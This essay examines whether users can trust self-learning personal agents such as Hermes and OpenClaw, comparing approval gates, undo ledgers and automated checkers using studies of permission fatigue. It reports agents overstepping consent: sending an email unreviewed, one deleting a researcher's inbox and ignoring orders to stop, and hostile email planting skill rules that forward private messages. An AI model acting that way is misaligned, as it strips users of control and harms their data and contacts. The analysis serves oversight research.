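A user trusts an agent with a task when they are willing to rely on it without checking every result. That trust is justified if the agent is reliable enough for the task, given the harm a mistake would do. Adoption only means people use the agent. The parent might use it every Monday and still check the archive afterwards, which is adoption with limited trust. If they stop checking after a few good weeks, they trust the agent, but that trust may not be justified.

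A few good weeks are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, even if it never changes. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 10% of Mondays still has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting through nine Mondays without one. If a background review edits the skill after the ninth Monday, the parent's confidence automatically carries over to the new version, even though much of the evidence from those nine runs may not apply to it.

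Learning from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe, as *TAME* (2026) also found, so trust that was once justified may later be misplaced. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) draws on older research to argue for "calibrated reliance", meaning that users can anticipate when an agent will recall something, ask a question or decline to share private information. Users of an agent that learns would have to keep revising those expectations.

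*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) measures trust by how often an agent avoided doing something its user hadn't agreed to, rather than by anyone's attitude. In one of the test's traps, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't approved sending it. OpenClaw avoided violations in 74% of the trap runs, and Fo, an assistant made by the researchers' own company, did so in 94%. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which accounts for part of the difference.

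The users in that test were simulated, so the percentages indicate how far trust would be justified in those situations, not whether people do trust either assistant. People could still trust an agent that scored badly if it were fluent and friendly.

### What people report about OpenClaw

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw for five tasks. For each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted to approve its actions. Trust averaged 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a file, comparing internships, planning a schedule and choosing the right version of an assignment. The desire to approve actions averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for each of the other tasks.

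The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret". Most students thought the email was adequate or good but regretted that the agent had sent it without showing it to them. One had explicitly told OpenClaw to send the message but still expected to review it first. The email also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70, so doubts about its quality may explain some of the lower trust. But the assignment check had higher stakes and didn't produce the same reaction, probably because the students could review the agent's choice before submitting anything.

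The schedule task is more relevant to learned skills because the agent, like a background review, wrote a file that the user didn't ask for. It saved the schedule there without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students expressed surprise, although the file was useful. Students might object less to a file that improved later work, but the experiment couldn't show this because it lasted 45 minutes and didn't test learning.

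*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period of everyday use. It analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments about people's own experience with OpenClaw. A language model classified each one by what the writer cared about and whether the agent had provided it. Posts about the agent acting on its own and freeing up its user were positive 77% of the time, compared with 54% for posts about seeing, approving and accounting for its actions and 47% for posts about whether it kept working reliably.

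In the posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, people rarely gave up OpenClaw after repeated failures. They changed the model or the hosting, or gave the agent easier work, and stopped expecting it to behave consistently. They kept using the agent but trusted it less. The posts can't show how common this was, because people who abandoned OpenClaw may also have stopped writing about it, and some users posted many times.

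The posts date from January 31 to April 26, when OpenClaw's learning was still experimental and off by default. Its users therefore found it inconsistent before it routinely rewrote its own skills. Learning could make the inconsistency worse or help by preventing repeated mistakes.

Few studies follow people long enough to show whether they trust an agent that changes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure trust immediately after people use a system. It cites one field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI despite recognising its imperfections. Their trust depended partly on transparency and the system's consistency. This suggests that people can accept a system's mistakes once they know what kind to expect, which is harder if the mistakes keep changing as the system learns.

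*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) tracked how 24 students reacted to an agent's memory over ten daily sessions of talking to it, but focused on familiarity, enjoyment and willingness to share personal information. Someone might enjoy talking to an agent that remembers them and still not want it to change how it handles their email.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has people read simulated week-long records of an agent's work and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's results are always correct, but in some records it ignores the user's wishes about when to suggest and when to act. A study of learned skills could adapt this method by keeping the results equally good while changing the agent's skills during the week, with and without telling the participants. This would separate people's reaction to change from their reaction to mistakes.

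### What Hermes's rise shows

Usage figures are much easier to find than studies of trust. By May 2026, Hermes had overtaken OpenClaw in daily tokens on OpenRouter. Hermes learned by default and OpenClaw didn't, but its higher usage doesn't prove that people preferred an agent that changed.

But Hermes used only about 20% more tokens than OpenClaw in June. If it needed 20% more tokens for the same job, the two programs did almost the same amount of work. Hermes's total includes its background reviews, and OpenClaw's includes work nobody had requested. One user in Ma and colleagues' collection was paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled.

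OpenRouter's data also excludes people who buy access directly from a model's developer or run a model at home. A few heavy users can affect its totals more than thousands of families who use an agent on their inbox once a week.

Even a reliable count of users wouldn't explain why they chose Hermes. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* attributes the growing interest in late April and May to releases that both made Hermes easier to use and improved its learning. It also mentions OpenClaw's security problems at launch, which had encouraged alternatives. Price and publicity could have contributed too. A user might have switched because Hermes was easier to install, and never looked at a skill it had learned.

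GitHub stars are an even weaker measure of trust. OpenClaw had more than 370,000 by August, even though Hermes had overtaken it on OpenRouter. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project without installing it, and people who stop using a program usually don't remove their star.

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) measures distrust, perceived risk and the intention to keep using OpenClaw as separate survey items, so a person can report all three. To learn whether people trust a changing agent, a survey would also have to ask whether they know that it changes. OpenClaw quietly changed a default in August, so some of its users may not know.

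## Is it better to approve changes first or undo them later?

A user can check a learned change before it takes effect, or let it take effect and reverse it if it turns out badly. Checking first works only if the user reads the change and recognises a bad one. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users by default to approve commands and file changes.

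### How people respond to approval requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

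Some of the change may have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more of their input, and some may have turned off requests they never liked. Programmers can also test an agent's work before relying on it, which is harder with a sorted inbox. Interrupting works only if somebody is watching. If the Monday routine runs at seven while the parent is asleep, nobody can stop the agent halfway through applying a bad rule.

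Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Someone who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones might have a similar approval rate.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but they also knew someone was evaluating them.

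An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the checker the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The decline over a session is an example of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. Someone who gets five requests may read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine request they are likely to approve a harmful one too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and often can't keep up.

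Some people respond to approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems.

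People outside software did better in a simpler test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated personal agent for a day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions.

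The participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The requests were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third contained a problem. In ordinary use, a reviewer might see dozens of good requests for every bad one. Thirty of 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for it. Some of them may have wanted the extra help.

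Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action from the start, but they felt just as much in control. A user's feeling of control is therefore a poor measure of how well an approval system works.

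Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about agents that ask for permission. About 48% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests people are less careful than they think. In the same survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during work, and 52% said they checked the result at the end.

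Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. If the parent clicks "approve" on ten archive requests while making breakfast, an agent that learns from approvals shouldn't conclude that the parent wants all such messages archived. Yan suggests that an agent could use repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, such as one for a single recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. This is safer than saving the rule automatically, but a tired user may approve the rule as quickly as the earlier requests.

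### Approving an action and approving an instruction

When the agent asks to archive one message from the gym, the parent can see the sender and subject, and the decision affects only that message. If the agent instead asks to save the rule "archive invoices", the parent has to decide about messages that haven't arrived yet.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. The same is true of a learned rule. To judge "archive invoices", the parent has to think of the plumber, whom the proposed change doesn't mention. It probably doesn't mention the gym either, because both programs' guidance says to leave accounts of particular incidents out of skills. The parent also has to guess how broadly a model will apply the rule.

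In other ways, a skill change is easier to review than an action. The agent proposes far fewer of them, and they are written in ordinary English. It can also finish the current task while a proposal waits, so the user is under less pressure to approve it quickly. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional document than to a stream of commands.

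However, a plan concerns a job the user has just requested and still has in mind. People may also reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they prefer another approach. None of these studies measured how often people catch a bad change to a skill. The 13.6% and 59.6% figures are the nearest available estimates, and the true figure could be outside that range.

Approving an instruction also doesn't restrict what the agent is able to do. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. Similarly, the line "Do not send them" in a skill works only if the model follows it.

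The user can also approve a method and still control how it is used. Suppose the agent learns to read bills, check them against earlier ones and prepare payments. The parent could approve that skill once but confirm every payment and where it goes.

### The controls in each program

Hermes and OpenClaw both offer ways to restrict learning, but their settings don't match exactly.

| Control | Hermes | OpenClaw | Main drawback |
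|---|---|---|---|
| No learned changes | Turn on the approval gate and accept nothing | Deny the agent access to skill_workshop | The user has to edit skills by hand |
| Learning only on request | Turn off automatic reviews, and use the gate to hold anything else the agent tries to save | "Off" mode, though the agent may still repair a learned skill during a conversation | The user has to recognise a lesson and ask the agent to save it |
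| Approval before saving | Turn on the approval gate | "Propose" mode, for background reviews | Good changes wait, and the user may accept bad ones without reading them |
| Immediate change with undo | Default | Default | The agent may use a bad rule before anyone notices |

One advantage of learning only on request, which the table doesn't show, is that the parent chooses the moment, so the original conversation is fresh in their mind when the agent writes the skill. But people rarely think to ask for a skill after a small correction, which is how an agent would learn about the school's no-reply address.

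Other agents build approval into the design instead of offering it as a setting. In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent can read skills and propose changes but can never write a skill directly. An earlier release enforced the confirmation step only in the user interface. Confirmation protects the user only if every way of changing the skill file requires it, so users have reason to check what it covers before relying on it.

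### Hermes's approval gate

Hermes's gate is a setting called skills.write_approval, which is off by default. When the user turns it on, Hermes holds every change the agent tries to make with its skill tool, including new skills, edits and deletions. It covers changes from ordinary conversations, background reviews and the "/learn" command. Held changes survive a restart.

The command "/skills pending" lists the waiting changes with a short description of each. "/skills diff" shows a diff, a comparison that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. For the parent's inbox skill, the diff might look like this:

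```
 ## Procedure
 1. List unread messages since Friday evening.
-2. Archive newsletters and delivery notices.
+2. Archive newsletters, delivery notices and invoices.
 3. Summarise the rest, with anything from the school first.
```

The change is easy to find in the diff because only one line differs. A description such as "improved archiving step" could hide it, so the parent should read the diff before typing "/skills approve" or "/skills reject". Hermes shortens long diffs in chat apps, so a parent using Telegram may have to open the full version on the computer. Hermes also accepts "all" in place of a single change, which makes it easy to approve or reject a long list without reading it.

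Nous Research recommends the approval gate for secure environments, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, and for anyone who wants to watch the learning process. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) notes that Hermes doesn't test its edits by default. The gate therefore lets the user check a new rule before the agent relies on it.

However, the skill gate doesn't cover memory, which has a separate approval setting. A parent who turns on only the skill gate could reject "archive invoices" as a skill change and later find that the agent had saved "the user doesn't need to see invoices" as a memory. The parent would need to turn on both settings to review both kinds of change.

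Nous Research says Hermes's approval gate covers the skill tool, so it may not catch edits the agent makes with ordinary file tools. Turning on Hermes's scanner for learned skills doesn't turn on approval.

Approval also delays useful lessons. If the agent learns that the school writes from a no-reply address, but the parent ignores the proposed change for a month, the agent may archive the school's messages on four more Mondays. The parent might reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't learn from corrections, when it has been waiting for permission to apply what it learned.

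### The ledger and rollback

If the gate is off, the user needs to be able to find and reverse changes. Hermes records each change in a file called the skill ledger. Each entry shows the kind of change and whether it came from the user, the agent during a conversation, or a background process. It also records each affected file before and after the change and, when available, the conversation that led to it.

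That last detail can make short, general rules easier to correct. A parent who finds "archive invoices" in June can trace the change to the original conversation and see that the remark was about a gym. They can then narrow the rule instead of deleting it.

The command "hermes curator rollback", followed by a ledger entry's identifier, restores the files that the recorded change affected. If the change created a file, Hermes removes it. Hermes first saves the current version so the user can reverse the rollback. If it can't save that version, it changes nothing. The user can also use the ledger to restore a skill that the agent deleted.

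Suppose the bad rule entered the inbox skill in March, and three useful corrections followed in April and May. Since the ledger stores whole files, restoring the version from before the March change would also discard those corrections. The parent would do better to remove the bad line by hand. Rollback is most useful soon after a change, before the agent has made further edits to the same file.

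For larger mistakes, Hermes can restore the whole collection of skills from a snapshot. It takes snapshots automatically only before merging skills, and keeps the two newest by default. The user can also take one at any time, for example before letting the agent work unattended for a week.

The ledger is an incomplete safeguard. If Hermes fails to write an entry, the skill change still goes ahead, so a few changes could go unrecorded. Once the ledger passes about 5 MB, Hermes compresses it and then, if necessary, drops the oldest entries. The ledger covers changes made through Hermes's skill tool, automatic maintenance and commands, but Nous Research doesn't list edits made in a text editor.

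### Pins and the "created_by" field

Hermes has two other features that users could mistake for protection against edits.

A pin keeps Hermes from archiving or deleting a skill, but the agent can still change the text. The parent could pin the inbox skill and find six months later that it is still there but the line "Do not send them" is gone. To keep the text fixed, the parent would have to make the file read-only for the account that runs Hermes. Nous Research suggests file permissions for shared skill folders, and the same method should work here. But then the agent also couldn't add the warning about the school's address.

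Hermes uses the "created_by" field to decide whether the Curator, its maintenance program, may archive a skill. The background review writes "agent" when it creates a skill. A skill that the agent writes during a conversation gets "learn", and a hand-written skill has no entry.

The user can hand any of their own skills over to the Curator with the "adopt" command, which changes the field to "agent". If the parent hands over the inbox skill they wrote, the agent will be recorded as its creator. Adoption doesn't restart the count of idle days, so the Curator may archive a long-unused skill on its next run.

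Older skills may have no reliable record of who wrote them. In Nous Research's sample report, 34 of the 112 unmanaged skills date from before the field existed. Hermes doesn't infer who wrote a skill from how often the agent has edited it, because the agent also edits many skills that users wrote. The ledger is a better guide to who made a particular change, as long as it still has the entry.

### What undo can't restore

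Undo restores a skill file. It doesn't reverse anything the agent did while following the bad version.

Suppose a background review changes "draft replies" to "send replies", and the agent answers three messages the next Monday. The parent notices and restores the old skill within a minute, but the replies are already in other people's inboxes. The parent could recover messages the agent deleted only if the mail service still had copies. Even an easily reversed action can have lasting effects. If the agent archives the plumber's invoice, the parent can move it back to the inbox but may still owe a late fee.

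OpenClaw's undo has the same limit. Irreversible actions may be more common for personal agents than in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, where only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the sample came from software development, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer, and sending email is an ordinary job for a personal agent.

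Users who undo a change also have to work out what damage it did. Hermes's usage counts and ledger don't list the messages the agent archived, so after restoring the skill, the parent would still have to look through the archive for invoices.

Undo still has an advantage over approval because good changes take effect without any work from the user. It also lets the parent judge a rule by its results, which are often easier to assess than its wording. For example, the parent is more likely to notice a wrongly archived invoice than the word "invoices" in a diff.

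Yan proposes a compromise for reversible actions: the agent announces what it is about to do, waits briefly so the user can cancel, and then goes ahead, with undo available afterwards. A learned rule could work the same way, perhaps taking effect a day after its notice. A weekly routine already has a similar delay between runs. If the agent changes the inbox skill on Monday afternoon and the parent reads the notice by Sunday, undo works as well as approval. But the parent has to see the notice, and OpenClaw's chat notices are off by default.

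### When is a review worth the time?

A rough calculation can show which changes deserve a review. Let p be the chance that a change is right, and k the number of bad runs that happen before anyone notices a wrong one. Each bad run costs h minutes. If a review catches a share c of bad changes and takes r minutes, it saves more time than it uses when

c(1 − p)kh > r

A change is bad with probability 1 − p, and a bad change wastes kh minutes in total. The review prevents only a share c of that loss. This calculation leaves out good changes that the user wrongly rejects.

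As an example with invented values, suppose 80% of changes are right (p = 0.8), the agent makes three bad runs before anyone notices, and a review catches half of the bad changes.

If a newsletter digest runs badly, the user might spend 10 minutes searching for a missing article, so the review saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. If a payment routine runs badly, the user might spend 500 minutes on phone calls and forms to recover the money, so the same review saves 150 minutes on average.

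Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, but a skill change takes longer to understand. If a careful review takes two minutes, it is barely worthwhile for the digest and clearly worthwhile for the payments. The result also depends on how many bad changes the reviewer catches:

| Share of bad changes caught | Basis | Saved per digest change | Saved per payment change |
|---|---|---|---|
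| 5% | Claude Code testers after 50 or more requests | 0.3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 13.6% | All Claude Code testers | 0.8 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 50% | Assumed above | 3 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants who approved every action | 3.6 minutes | 179 minutes |

At the Claude Code testers' rates, reviewing changes to the digest would waste the parent's time. Reviewing payment changes is worthwhile in every row, but it may still give too little protection. Without a review, the expected loss from each payment change is 0.2 × 3 × 500 = 300 minutes. A tired reviewer who catches 5% of bad changes reduces this only to 285. The parent should also confirm each payment or use an account with a low spending limit. Either would reduce the loss even when the review fails.

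Having to review every change can also make people worse at catching mistakes in the important ones. Suppose the parent's attention to skill changes declines as the Claude Code testers' attention to commands did. If the parent sees a payment change early, they have a 17% chance of catching a mistake, and the review saves 51 minutes on average. If they see it after approving 50 changes to the digest, the chance is 5% and the review saves 15 minutes. The parent may be safer if the agent never asks them to approve digest changes.

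The difference between approval and undo is greatest when the parent doesn't look at a change at all. Under approval, an unread change waits, and under undo, it takes effect. Let b be the number of minutes that a good change saves on each run. An unread change is then worth applying if

pb > (1 − p)h

If a good change saves five minutes, the average gain is 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes per run. The average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes for the digest and 0.2 × 500 = 100 minutes for the payment routine. An unread change should therefore take effect if it is to the digest but wait for approval if it is to the payment routine.

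Both calculations are rough, because the parent doesn't know p and can only guess at k. A mistake in the digest may be obvious the same day, while a payment to the wrong account could go unnoticed until a reminder arrives. But even large errors in these guesses wouldn't change the advice for payments.

### Could a model do the reviewing?

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated checker's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. A similar checker could review every learned change and show the user only the doubtful ones, which would reduce approval fatigue.

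The checker does worse on the kind of mistake that matters most for learned skills. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker counted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

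Turning a remark about the gym into a rule for all invoices is the same kind of error. A model that reviews skill changes could easily accept "archive invoices" because the parent did mention invoices. It would probably be better at catching a change that deletes "Do not send them", since that removes an explicit restriction. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

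### OpenClaw's early advice

OpenClaw's May 2026 guide told users to start with approval. They could switch to automatic changes after seeing what kinds of skills the agent proposed. It advised against automatic changes in five situations:

- The workspace contains sensitive procedures.
- The agent works on untrusted input.
- A broad team shares the skills.
- The user is still adjusting the prompts or the scanner's rules.
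- The model often handles hostile web pages or email.

Most of this advice fits the calculation. A mistake in a sensitive procedure does more harm, which raises h. Untrusted or hostile material and a system the user is still adjusting both make a bad change more likely, which lowers p. In a shared collection of skills, many people may use a bad rule before anyone notices, which raises k.

The guide leaves out c, the share of bad changes that a reviewer catches. For example, it recommends approval for shared skills, but a large team could produce so many proposals that its reviewers stop reading them. The studies of Claude Code suggest that such a team should also limit how many changes each reviewer receives.

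Starting with approval gives the user some evidence about p, but only a limited amount. If the parent reads the first 20 proposals and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad changes could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be good enough for the digest but not for payments. The parent also has to read those 20 proposals carefully, since missed mistakes would make the agent look better than it is.

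For the newsletter digest, the calculation seems to support automatic changes because a mistake wastes only ten minutes, but the guide advises against them because the agent reads email from strangers. The guide is right if the agent can do more than produce a digest. A planted rule could then make it forward private messages, which would do far more harm than wasting ten minutes.

If the parent limits the digest agent's account to reading newsletters, a bad rule can do little more than spoil the digest, so automatic changes with undo are reasonable. For the payment routine, the parent should turn on approval for changes and also confirm each payment. Hermes's approval gate is a single switch for all skills, so the simplest way to treat the two routines differently may be to run them in separate profiles. In OpenClaw, the parent can store the payment procedure with the hand-written skills,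 which background learning doesn't edit.
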